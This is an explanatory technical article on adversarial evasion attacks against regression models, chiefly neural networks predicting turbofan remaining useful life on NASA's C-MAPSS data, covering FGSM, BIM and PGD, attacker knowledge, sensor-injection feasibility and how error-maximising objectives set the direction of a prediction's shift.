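# Adversarial attacks on regression models: pushing remaining-useful-life predictions up, down or away from the truth

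## What does a remaining-useful-life predictor do, and how can its inputs be attacked?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to the model's input that makes its output wrong. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as a price. In predictive maintenance, where operators schedule repairs from sensor data rather than by the calendar, that number is often a machine's remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of operating cycles left before the machine fails or must come out of service. A wrong prediction can lead operators to service a healthy engine or, more dangerously, to keep flying a worn one because its RUL was overestimated.

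### From sensor readings to one number

The usual test bed for RUL prediction is C-MAPSS, a set of simulated turbofan-engine records from NASA. In NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), each row is a snapshot of one engine during one operating cycle. Its 26 columns give the engine number, the cycle number, three operating settings and 21 sensor measurements. FD001, the simplest of the four subsets, holds 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all at sea level and all developing the same fault in the high-pressure compressor. Each engine starts with its own unknown amount of wear, and the readings contain noise. The training records run until the engine fails, while the test records stop earlier, and the task is to predict how many cycles were left.

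To prepare the raw FD001 table, Hossain, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life*, drop the seven of 21 sensors whose readings barely change over an engine's life. They then rescale each of the remaining 14 to run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest reading that any training engine produced. Another common choice is to subtract the sensor's mean and divide by its standard deviation, as in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The rescaling sets the units in which the size of an attack is later stated.

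A single snapshot gives little information about a trend, so the model receives a window of consecutive cycles. Hossain and colleagues use 40 cycles, so their model takes in 40 × 14 = 560 numbers and outputs one. During training, the window slides along each engine's record one cycle at a time, and each window's label is the RUL at its last cycle. For a test engine, the model gets only the final 40 cycles of the record. Nguyen and colleagues use windows of 30 cycles, and some of the attack experiments use 80 or 100.

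The label itself usually has a ceiling. For an engine that fails at cycle T, the label at cycle t is

$$y_t = \min(125,\; T - t).$$

An engine that fails after 192 cycles therefore has a label of 125 until cycle 67, after which the label falls by one per cycle. Labels are capped because a healthy engine shows little sign of wear, so a network has almost no evidence for telling 180 remaining cycles from 150. The cap concentrates training on the part of the engine's life when degradation is visible. Nguyen and colleagues describe 125 as the convention in most deep-learning work on C-MAPSS, though *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction* (Abdullah, 2026) uses 130. The cap applies to the labels but not necessarily to the predictions. Abdullah's network, for example, ends in a plain linear layer, which can output values above the cap.

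The predictor in between is usually a neural network. Convolutional networks (CNNs) pass small filters along the time axis. Recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the lighter gated recurrent unit (GRU), process the cycles in order and carry a memory forward. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For regression the standard loss is the squared error, (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y the true value, averaged over all the training windows. Researchers then usually report accuracy as the root mean square error (RMSE),

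$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2},$$

which has the convenient property of being in cycles again. On FD001, Nguyen and colleagues got 15.5 cycles from a deliberately small LSTM, and Hossain and colleagues got 10.0 from a combination of four networks. Squaring discards the sign, so a prediction 20 cycles too high and one 20 cycles too low count the same.

### The budget and the gradient

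An attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the input. Write x for the clean window and δ for the change, so that the model receives x + δ. Without some limit on δ the exercise would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the whole record with that of a different engine. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value:

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

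Every one of the 560 numbers may move by up to ε, all at once.

How large a change ε allows depends on how the data was scaled. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020), an early study of such attacks on RUL models, used ε = 0.3 on normalised data and described the result as stealthy because the altered readings often stay within the sensor's normal bounds. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, 0.3 is nearly a third of the distance between the lowest and highest readings in the whole training fleet, and a reading can stay in bounds but still look odd next to the previous flight's. On a scale of standard deviations, the same 0.3 would be a much smaller shift.

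The attacker tries to make an objective J, a function of the model's output, as large as possible within the budget. The choice of J determines where the attack pushes the prediction, and the algorithms below work for any J with a usable gradient. They use the gradient of J with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which J changes when one of the 560 input values changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the model's parameters. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, gives all 560 rates in one pass.

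Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in output. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the output, and the total increase is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For example, with 560 inputs, weights all of size 1 and an ε of 0.05, the output would rise by 28 cycles. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the output by little more than one cycle. RUL networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, including LSTMs, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

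### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, applies this idea in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient at the clean input, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every input value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)).$$

The step is optimal within the budget if the model is linear and the objective rises with its output. For a neural network, it is optimal only for a linear approximation of J around x, and the slope may change as the input moves the full ε.

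The basic iterative method (BIM) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it for images. Starting from x₀ = x, each round computes

$$x_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k))\big),$$

where α is the step size and "clip" moves any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues ran enough steps for pixels to reach that edge. Mode and Hoque, adapting the method to sensor series, set α to ε divided by the number of steps: 100 steps of 0.003 for a budget of 0.3. With that setting a reading gets to the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign through all 100 steps. Where the sign flips, steps cancel. This probably explains their observation that BIM's altered readings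 lie closer to the originals than FGSM's, since FGSM spends the full budget on every reading with a nonzero gradient. It also means that the clipping never has anything to do.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around x.
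2. Compute the gradient of J there and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region, which for this kind of budget is the same operation as BIM's clipping.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Optionally, restart from another random point, and keep whichever final input gives the highest J.

PGD is called "descent" even though the attacker is maximizing J, which is equivalent to minimizing −J. The random start matters because J has many local maxima, and a search from a fixed point can end at a poor one. To check how much these local maxima weaken the attack, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times from random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took as evidence that PGD does about as well as any method that uses only gradients. These results come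 from image classifiers and may not carry over to recurrent networks fed with sensor data.

Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023) brought PGD to RUL prediction in *RobustPdM*, using up to 30 restarts. Their printed pseudocode omits the gradient step inside the loop and only clips, so anyone reproducing the attack should work from Mądry and colleagues' version.

### What the attacker knows

All three methods need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses those parameters is called white-box. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker knows the full system, including its training data. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and has two main options. The first is to query the model repeatedly and estimate the gradient from its outputs. The second,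 called transfer, is to train a substitute model, compute the altered input on it, and feed that input to the target. Transfer often works because inputs that mislead one network tend to mislead others trained for the same task. It can also be tried on models with no useful gradient. The last stage of Hossain and colleagues' predictor, for example, is a set of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

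The term "black-box" is used for attackers who know quite different amounts about their target. Mode and Hoque tested transfer by computing altered inputs on one of three networks (a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU) and applying them to the other two. All three networks were trained on FD001, so the attacker has the target's training data but lacks its parameters. Kundu and colleagues likewise define a black-box attacker as someone who has access to the data but no knowledge of the model. NIST would classify access to data from the same distribution as "gray-box", between white-box and black-box. An attacker who had to guess what the data was and how it was prepared might do considerably worse.

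### How false readings could reach the model

NIST uses "evasion" for changing a model's inputs at prediction time and "poisoning" for corrupting its training data. The subject here is only evasion, although if a system retrains on incoming data, the same false readings could also poison the model.

Kundu and colleagues describe such a system. Sensors on the machine send readings to a nearby "edge" computer, which cleans them and runs the trained network. Cloud servers store the data and retrain the network from time to time, and an engineer reads the predicted RUL from a dashboard. In a false data injection attack, the attacker compromises either the sensors or their link to the edge computer, records the true readings and substitutes false ones. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (2019) had already tested RUL models against injection that ran either continuously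 or for an interim period. Mode and Hoque added the use of a model's gradient to compute the injected values.

For aircraft, both attack papers assume the attacker has access to the controller area network (CAN) bus, shared wiring over which onboard devices exchange messages. They rely on a 2019 US government alert, CISA's *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*, which warned that a device attached to such a bus could inject false engine telemetry. The research behind the alert is reported in *Investigating CAN Bus Network Integrity in Avionics Systems* (Kiley, 2019). In a laboratory, Kiley made two commercial avionics systems display false oil-pressure readings. CAN messages normally carry no proof of who sent them, so the receiving devices accepted the false ones.

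But the systems were of a kind popular with pilots of small aircraft, and both Kiley and the alert assume an attacker with unsupervised physical access to the aircraft, which Kiley calls very difficult to get. The evidence applies even less to large airliners, whose turbofans C-MAPSS resembles. AIN's *Putting the CAN Bus Hack into Context* (2019) noted that the Airbus A380 uses CAN for entertainment systems but not for vital avionics, and *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024) names two other standards, ARINC 429 and AFDX, as the primary ones in commercial aviation. Kundu and colleagues also cite GPS spoofing to show that false data can get in without direct access. That is true of GPS, but forging a radio signal does not let an attacker set 14 engine sensors to chosen values.

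Access to the bus would not be enough either. The full white-box attack assumes the attacker can read and precisely rewrite every value in all 14 sensor channels across the whole window, and knows the scaling constants, the window length and the network's parameters. In a nonlinear network, the best change to the first reading in a window depends on later readings, so an attacker intercepting live data would have to commit to that change before those readings existed. Rewriting a stored record before the model processes it avoids this problem, but requires breaking into the system that holds the record rather than attaching a device to a wire.

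These experiments are still useful, even if no attacker has white-box access today. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. NIST reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and that the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

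## How does attacking a number differ from attacking a class label?

Attackers use the same algorithms against classifiers and regression models, but the attacks differ in what the attacker can aim for and in how to tell whether the attack worked.

### A label has a boundary

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores vary smoothly with the input, but the label changes only when another class's score becomes the highest. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, and an attack fails unless it moves the input across that boundary. In an example from *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025), altering each pixel by at most 0.01 changes an image classifier's output from "Samoyed", at 88% confidence, to "crane", at nearly 100%. If the alteration had only cut the confidence in "Samoyed" to 60%, the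 label would still have been correct and the attack would have failed.

A classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on how many inputs lie near a boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) proved a version of this in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They compared a classifier's error rate under attack with the error rate of the best possible classifier without an attack. To within a factor of two, the difference equals the classifier's ordinary excess error plus the probability that an input lies close enough to a boundary for the attacker to change its label.

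For a single input, one can estimate the budget the attacker needs. Write g(x) for the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. To a first approximation, a budget of ε can shrink this gap by at most ε‖∇g(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. As Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, showed, the label can then change only if

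$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert_1}.$$

The right-hand side is a minimum budget, and it depends only on the model and the input.

For a regression model f, the same approximation gives a shift of up to ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ in either direction. Unless the gradient is zero, any budget above zero gives some shift. The minimum budget therefore depends on what shift θ is chosen to count as a success, and equals θ/‖∇f(x)‖₁. In the earlier linear example, with 560 inputs and weights all of size 1, a 10-cycle shift takes an ε of about 0.018 and a 1-cycle shift takes about 0.0018. Neither figure is more correct, because, as Balda and colleagues write, there is "no natural margin in regression tasks".

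They also point out that this makes the attacker's problem simpler in one way, because in regression the attacker only has to maximise the change in the output. In classification, the input change that moves the scores the most may push the input further from the decision boundary and leave the label unchanged.

### Someone has to choose the threshold

Research on self-driving cars offers two examples of how people choose θ. The models in question take a camera image and output a steering angle. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained a second network, φ, to add fog to photographs of roads, and defined a successful attack as one that causes a minimum deviation:

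$$|f(\varphi(x)) - f(x)| \ge \theta.$$

They set θ to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. To train φ, they rewrote the condition as a loss, θ − |f(φ(x)) − f(x)|, and minimised it together with other losses that keep the fog realistic.

In this loss, however, θ is only an added constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The loss keeps falling as the deviation grows past the threshold, and Machiraju and Balasubramanian report an average deviation of about 1 radian, twice the minimum. They also report that θ = 0 ruined the images and that θ = 1 made training take longer. Neither result follows from the formula, so the cause may be their stopping rule or chance differences between runs. Replacing the loss with max(0, θ − |f(φ(x)) − f(x)|) would make θ a real threshold, because the loss would stop at zero once the deviation reached θ.

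In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attack steering and speed predictions together by adding one fixed perturbation to every frame of a driving video. They count a frame as a success if the prediction moves by more than a threshold in the chosen direction. On one model, the same attack succeeded on 96.3% of frames at a threshold of 3.5 degrees, 76.5% at 21 degrees and 45.4% at 28 degrees.

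A success rate for an attack on a regression model means little without the threshold that defines success. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that predict the pressure and flow velocity throughout a heat exchanger of a kind studied for nuclear reactors. When the attacker could change one of the 102 inputs, the success rate on one network, MIMONet, was 100% if success meant a 10% change in the predicted field, 55.8% at 20%, 9.4% at 30% and zero at 40%.

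Roy and colleagues adapted their method from the one-pixel attack, which changes a classifier's label by altering a single pixel, and they list four things that had to change:

1. An error threshold replaces the flipped label as the test of success.
2. The attacker maximises the error across the predicted field instead of the chance of a misclassification.
3. Physical limits, such as the calibration range of a sensor, replace the 0–255 range of a pixel.
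4. The inputs are different kinds of physical quantity that need separate limits, whereas pixels are all alike.

Only the first two follow from the output being continuous. The other two would also apply to a classifier that used the same sensors to label engines "healthy" or "faulty".

A third formulation drops the budget and looks for the smallest change that does the job. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, a 2019 paper on models that estimate a number from brain-wave recordings, solves

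$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') - y \ge t,$$

where y is the true value and t is the threshold. The downward version requires f(x') ≤ y − t. Because this threshold is relative to the truth, the model's existing error counts towards it. If the clean prediction is already t too high, the smallest successful change is no change at all.

### The true answer can move as well

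A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel has changed by 0.01, but a small change in sensor readings may change the true RUL. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, argue that the output of a regression model must change when its input does. An engine that runs slightly hotter than another may be slightly more worn, in which case a model that gave both the same RUL would be wrong about at least one of them. Nguyen and Raff's own experiments nevertheless assume that the attack does not change the true value. They concede in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true", but they do not know the function that generates the true values.

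If that function, f\*, were available, one could separate the legitimate part of a shift from the rest. Only a model for which

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| > |f^*(x+\delta) - f^*(x)|$$

would be reacting too strongly. Nguyen and Raff estimate the right-hand side from the training data, as the difference between an example's label and that of its nearest neighbour. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, deal with the problem through the budget. They let the attacker change wind speeds by about 0.5 metres per second. Judging by the steepest part of a common turbine's power curve, a real change of that size should never alter the power generated by more than 10% of the turbine's rated power. A forecast that moves much further than that has moved more than the wind could explain.

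The problem also exists in classification. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, a 2025 paper, counts only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. But the problem is more widespread in regression, because a true number can change slightly almost anywhere, not just near the true boundary as a label does. People can also check images. Machiraju and Balasubramanian, for example, require that a human would steer the same way with and without the fog. Hardly anyone could look at 560 altered sensor readings and say whether the engine's RUL should be different.

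When an attacker falsifies a model's input, the error against the original true value measures the harm, but a large error does not prove that the model is fragile. An engine with 60 cycles left still has 60 cycles left after an attacker rewrites its readings, so 60 remains the right value to compare with the prediction. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) uses the same convention, comparing the prediction for the altered input with the true function at the unaltered one. But suppose the forged readings look exactly like those of an engine with 40 cycles left, and the model outputs 40. It has responded correctly to the data it received, and a model that ignored such readings would do worse on unaltered data. A smaller perturbation limit ε makes this kind of forgery less likely, which is one reason to distrust results that depend on a large ε.

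### What the attacker can aim for

Since no boundary defines success, the attacker has to choose what to maximise. There are five common choices. To compare them, take an engine with a true RUL of 55 cycles and a clean prediction of 60, and suppose that the budget lets the attacker move the prediction anywhere between 48 and 70. A perfect search would then give these results:

| Attack | Objective J to maximise | Attacked prediction |
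|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, against the truth | $(f(x+\delta) - y)^2$ | 70 |
| Error-maximising, against the clean prediction | $(f(x+\delta) - f(x))^2$ | 48 |
| Upward | $f(x+\delta)$ | 70 |
| Downward | $-f(x+\delta)$ | 48 |
| Targeted, with $y_{\text{target}} = 65$ | $-(f(x+\delta) - y_{\text{target}})^2$ | 65 |

The two error-maximising attacks push the prediction in opposite directions. Measured from the truth, 70 is the further end of the range (15 cycles against 7), but measured from the clean prediction, 48 is further (12 against 10). Peng and Yang write the largest error against the truth in terms of the highest reachable prediction u and the lowest reachable prediction l:

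$$\left| y - \frac{u+l}{2} \right| + \frac{u-l}{2}.$$

The first term is the distance from the truth to the midpoint of the reachable range, and the second is half the range's width. Here they are 4 and 11, which add up to the 15 cycles above.

The choice of reference point matters less when averaged over many inputs. Peng and Yang proved that the mean squared error under the worst attack is between one fifth and twice the sum of the model's ordinary mean squared error and the mean squared distance that an attack can move its predictions. If either the error under attack or this sum is small, the other can't be very large. This result limits the average size of the error but doesn't determine its direction for any particular engine.

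The objectives also require different knowledge. To increase a prediction's error against the truth, an attacker needs the true value. Researchers have this value for the C-MAPSS test engines, but nobody has it for an engine in service, because the engine has not failed yet. Peng and Yang distinguish attackers who know the true outcome in advance from those who must work from an estimate of the underlying function. An attacker can instead measure the error from the clean prediction, which can be computed from the model. Pushing a prediction up or down requires no reference value.

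Upward and downward attacks have no counterpart when the classes are unordered. "Crane" is neither higher nor lower than "Samoyed", so an attacker can ask only for any wrong label or for a particular one. With two classes, even that distinction disappears: as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, notes, getting "malicious" wrong is the same as getting "benign". One might expect a number that can go up or down to behave like a two-class label, but it doesn't. A binary label has only one way to change, and its current value determines which. A prediction of 60 cycles can go either way. (Ordered classes, such as "healthy", "worn" and "critical", do have an up and a down, and so does the score of any single class.)

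An attacker with something to gain cares which way the prediction moves. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) gives the example of a seller who falsifies information about a property to get a higher valuation. An attack that only maximises error might lower the valuation instead. Something similar may have happened in the steering experiments of Zhang, Keung and colleagues, who compared their method with DeepBillboard, an older attack that uses the absolute steering error and so ignores its sign. The aim was to steer right, but on one model DeepBillboard's average shift was to the left in three of seven real-world videos. The researchers suggest the missing sign as a possible cause. It can't be the only cause, because another attack in the comparison was designed to steer in a chosen direction and still went the wrong way in four of the videos.

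Hitting a chosen value is fairly easy when the output is one number. If the network is a continuous function, the attacker can reach every value between l and u, and if the target is outside that range, the attack can still move the prediction to the nearer end. Sequences are harder because one perturbation has to move many outputs to their targets at once. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021) gave this difficulty as the reason most earlier attacks on regression models were untargeted. Success is again a matter of degree. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), a targeted attack with ε = 0.2 on a house-price model cut the typical distance between prediction and target from 2.27 to 0.36, in the dataset's units.

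### Untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks

Heinrich and colleagues sort these aims into three categories. An untargeted attack maximises the loss against the truth, and a targeted attack minimises the distance to a value or pattern that the attacker has chosen. Between them is the semi-targeted attack, which maximises the loss while keeping the output within certain constraints. With a lower bound a and an upper bound b, it solves

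$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le f(x+\delta) \le b.$$

For the engine above, bounds of 50 and 66 would give an attacked prediction of 66. PGD has no built-in way to limit the output, so Heinrich and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective whenever the prediction leaves the permitted range. They give the penalty a weight of 1,000, which makes getting the prediction into the range far more important than increasing the error.

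They add constraints because an untargeted attacker cannot control how wrong the prediction becomes, and the result may be so unrealistic that someone notices it. For RUL, obvious cases would be a prediction of 180 cycles from a model whose training labels stopped at 125, or an engine that seems to gain 70 cycles of remaining life overnight. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), a study of 5G signal-loss prediction, also argues that a very strong deviation will look like an outlier.

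The heat-exchanger experiments support this. Roy and colleagues checked whether the outputs of successful attacks stayed within three standard deviations of normal predictions. When the attacker changed one input, every output stayed within that range on all four networks. With three inputs, the share fell to between 0 and 28%, and with ten it was zero. Changing more inputs produced larger errors, but this simple check would have caught most of them. A cruder way to limit the error is to stop the attack early, as in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), where the attack on models that rate the emotions in music ends once the error reaches a preset level.

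Heinrich and colleagues class upward and downward attacks as semi-targeted, with the direction of the error as a constraint. This is nearly the same as maximising or minimising the prediction f. An attacker who wants the largest error with the prediction above the truth will seek the highest prediction the budget allows. The two formulations differ when the model underestimates so badly that the budget cannot raise the prediction to the truth. The constrained problem then has no solution, but f can still be maximised.

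Other papers use the words differently. Zhang, Keung and colleagues call an attack "targeted" even if it only makes the steering value bigger or smaller, and the "target" in the brain-wave paper is a minimum overestimate rather than a value to hit. Bouchet and Vidal, who use attacks as a tool for optimisation, define a "directional" attack as one that brings the output change as close as possible to a step of length one in the desired direction. For a model with a single output and a squared-error loss, the ideal shift would be exactly one unit. If the model predicted RUL in cycles, a directional attack upward would aim to add one cycle, while an ordinary upward attack would add as many as the budget allowed.

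## What does an attack that maximises error do to a single prediction?

Researchers usually have the attacker maximise the squared error against the true value. Nguyen and Raff define their attacker this way, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes the matching theoretical measure, the expected value of the largest squared error an attack can cause, as widely adopted. Although squaring discards the sign of the error, a gradient step on this objective pushes a single prediction further in the direction in which it was already wrong.

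### The gradient of the squared error

Write d = f(x) − y for the signed error of the clean prediction, which is positive if the model overestimates. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error at the clean input is

$$\nabla_x \big(f(x) - y\big)^2 = 2\big(f(x) - y\big)\,\nabla f(x) = 2d\,\nabla f(x).$$

Here 2d is a single number that multiplies every component of ∇f(x). FGSM keeps only the signs, so as long as d is not zero, the altered input is

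$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(d) \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

The attack moves every input value in the direction that raises the prediction if d is positive, and in the opposite direction if d is negative. To a first approximation, the prediction moves by the full reachable shift, so the size of the error grows from |d| to |d| + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁.

The shape of the budget affects the size of the shift but not its direction. Balda and colleagues derived the best step for a family of budgets, including limits on the Euclidean length of the change and on the sum of the absolute changes. In each case the step follows the gradient of the objective, so it takes its sign from d.

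Other loss functions give the same FGSM step. The gradient of any loss ℓ(d) is ℓ′(d)∇f(x), and FGSM uses only the sign of ℓ′(d), not its size. The absolute error |d| has a slope of +1 when d is positive and −1 when it is negative. The NASA score also rises as d moves away from zero in either direction, but more steeply on the positive side because it penalises overestimates more heavily. All three losses therefore have slopes with the same sign as d.

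Choosing the NASA score as the objective therefore does not direct an attack towards dangerous overestimates. If the model underestimates an engine's RUL by 2 cycles, FGSM on the NASA score lowers the prediction further, exactly as it would on the squared error. The same holds for every step of BIM and PGD, since they also use only the sign of the gradient. The asymmetry of the score matters only if the attacker compares finished attacks. If one altered input has an error of +12 cycles and another has −13, the underestimate is worse by squared error, but the overestimate is worse by the NASA score.

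### A prediction of 62 cycles

Take a model with three sensor inputs and a clean prediction of 62 cycles. Suppose its local gradient is (40, −25, 15) cycles per unit of normalised sensor value and the budget ε is 0.05. The absolute values of the gradient sum to 80, so the reachable shift is 0.05 × 80 = 4 cycles. The first sensor contributes 2 cycles of this, the second 1.25 and the third 0.75. One FGSM step on the squared error then gives the following results for three possible true values:

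| True value | d | Gradient of squared error | Change to the sensors | Attacked prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +2 | (160, −100, 60) | (+0.05, −0.05, +0.05) | 66 |
| 64 | −2 | (−160, 100, −60) | (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05) | 58 |
| 62 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | none | 62 |

The model and the sensor readings are the same in all three rows. In the first two, the error triples from 2 cycles to 6, but the attacked predictions end up 8 cycles apart. The size of d does not affect where the attack moves the prediction. With a true value of 61.9, the prediction would still go to 66, and with a true value of 62.1, it would go to 58. For an accurate model, the direction of the attack therefore depends on an error that may be little more than noise.

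Across a fleet, such an attack spreads the predictions out instead of moving them all one way. For the engines in the first two rows, the average signed error is zero both before and after the attack, but the mean squared error rises from 4 to 36. If the attacker had raised both predictions by 4 cycles, the errors would be +6 and +2, and the mean squared error would be only 20. For any linear model whose errors average zero, a uniform upward shift of s adds s² to the mean squared error, while an FGSM attack with the same budget adds s² plus 2s times the mean absolute error.

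*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, a study of 5G signal loss, compared two such attacks on a linear regression model. In one, the sign of the gradient varied between records. In the other, the researchers fixed the sign so as to raise the predicted loss. A linear model has the same ∇f everywhere, so in ordinary FGSM the step reverses between records only when the sign of the model's error changes. The paper reports that the model was most vulnerable to the fixed-sign attack, which raised the mean squared error from 38.5 to 51.4. But with known true values and an equal budget, ordinary FGSM would increase the error at least as much. If d is the original error and s is the size of the shift in the prediction, ordinary FGSM produces an error of |d| + s, which is never smaller than the |d + s| produced by the fixed-sign attack. The varying-sign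 attack must therefore have differed from ordinary FGSM in some other way, or had a different budget.

### When the clean prediction stands in for the truth

In the last row of the table, the clean prediction equals the true value. The attacker could create an error of 4 cycles by moving the prediction to 58 or 66, but the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A model is almost never exactly right on real data, but the same problem arises whenever the attacker doesn't know the true value and uses the clean prediction in its place. The objective is then the squared distance from the clean prediction, which has its minimum of zero at δ = 0, so the gradient there is zero for every model and every input. Taking more steps doesn't help, because each one starts from the same point. BIM therefore stalls, as does PGD in the form that Nguyen and Raff use, which starts at the clean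 input. (Their own attacks are unaffected because they measure the error from the true value.) Someone who ran such an attack without checking would see no change in any prediction and might conclude that the model was perfectly robust.

Balda and colleagues noticed this in 2018 and proposed computing the gradient at a random point near the clean input. If the random offset is r, the prediction there differs from the clean one by about ∇f(x)·r, which is almost never exactly zero, and the gradient becomes approximately

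$$2\big(\nabla f(x) \cdot r\big)\,\nabla f(x).$$

In the 62-cycle example, a random offset of (0.02, 0.01, −0.03) raises the prediction by 0.1 cycles, so the attack then pushes it up to 66. An offset of (0.01, 0.02, −0.01) lowers the prediction by 0.25 cycles, so the attack pushes it down to 58. In the one-step version, the attacker uses the random point only to compute the gradient, then applies the full budget from the clean input. PGD's usual random start solves the problem in much the same way. But the direction now depends on chance, and in a linear model half of all random starts lead to a higher prediction and half to a lower one.

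The same problem arises with classifiers. Virtual adversarial training uses unlabelled examples to make a classifier's output more stable, and without labels, the only available reference is the model's own clean output. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that the first derivative of the objective is zero at the clean input, so the method needs the second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. The most damaging small change of a given length lies along the Hessian's dominant eigenvector, the direction in which the objective curves most. The method finds this direction by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. One multiplication was enough for good results on several benchmarks. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) applies the same argument and one-step approximation to radio signals.

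For a model with one output and a squared distance, the Hessian is 2∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ. Multiplying it by a random vector r gives 2(∇f(x)·r)∇f(x), which is the expression above, so power iteration and a random start are the same remedy here. One round finds the right line exactly but doesn't determine which direction to take along it.

In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu and Ruan (2021) used the gradient of the model's output f, or of −f, to push the steering command in a chosen direction. They did not use the error because a moving car has no single correct steering command to compare the prediction with.

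In their description of the first gradient attacks on RUL models, Mode and Hoque use one symbol, an RUL with a hat over the U, for both the network's output and the "correct label" in the cost function. Read literally, their FGSM and BIM algorithms compare the prediction with itself. With a squared-error cost, the gradient would be zero and neither attack would change any readings. Their attacks did change the predictions, raising some and lowering others, so the code must have done something different. Most likely it used the true RUL, and the direction of each change depended on whether the model had overestimated or underestimated that engine's RUL.

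Mode and Hoque describe the attacker's aim as triggering "either an early or delayed maintenance". With this cost function, the attacker could not choose which of the two to trigger.

### The wrong direction

In a linear model, the attacker maximises the error by pushing the prediction further in the direction it is already wrong, because the prediction can move equally far up and down. In a nonlinear model the two distances may differ, since the slope can steepen in one direction and flatten in the other.

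Suppose again that the clean prediction is 62 and the true value 64, so that d = −2. This time the budget allows the prediction to rise by 15 cycles but to fall by only 4. An attack that follows the gradient of the squared error lowers the prediction to 58, an error of 6 cycles. Raising it to 77 would give an error of 13 cycles, but the prediction would first have to pass through 64, where the error is zero. Gradient ascent with small steps will not take this route, because the squared error would have to fall from 4 to 0 before it could rise to 169.

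Let a be the distance the prediction can move in the direction of its existing error, and b the distance it can move the other way. Following the gradient gives an error of |d| + a, while going the other way gives b − |d|. The gradient therefore leads in the wrong direction whenever

$$b - a > 2|d|.$$

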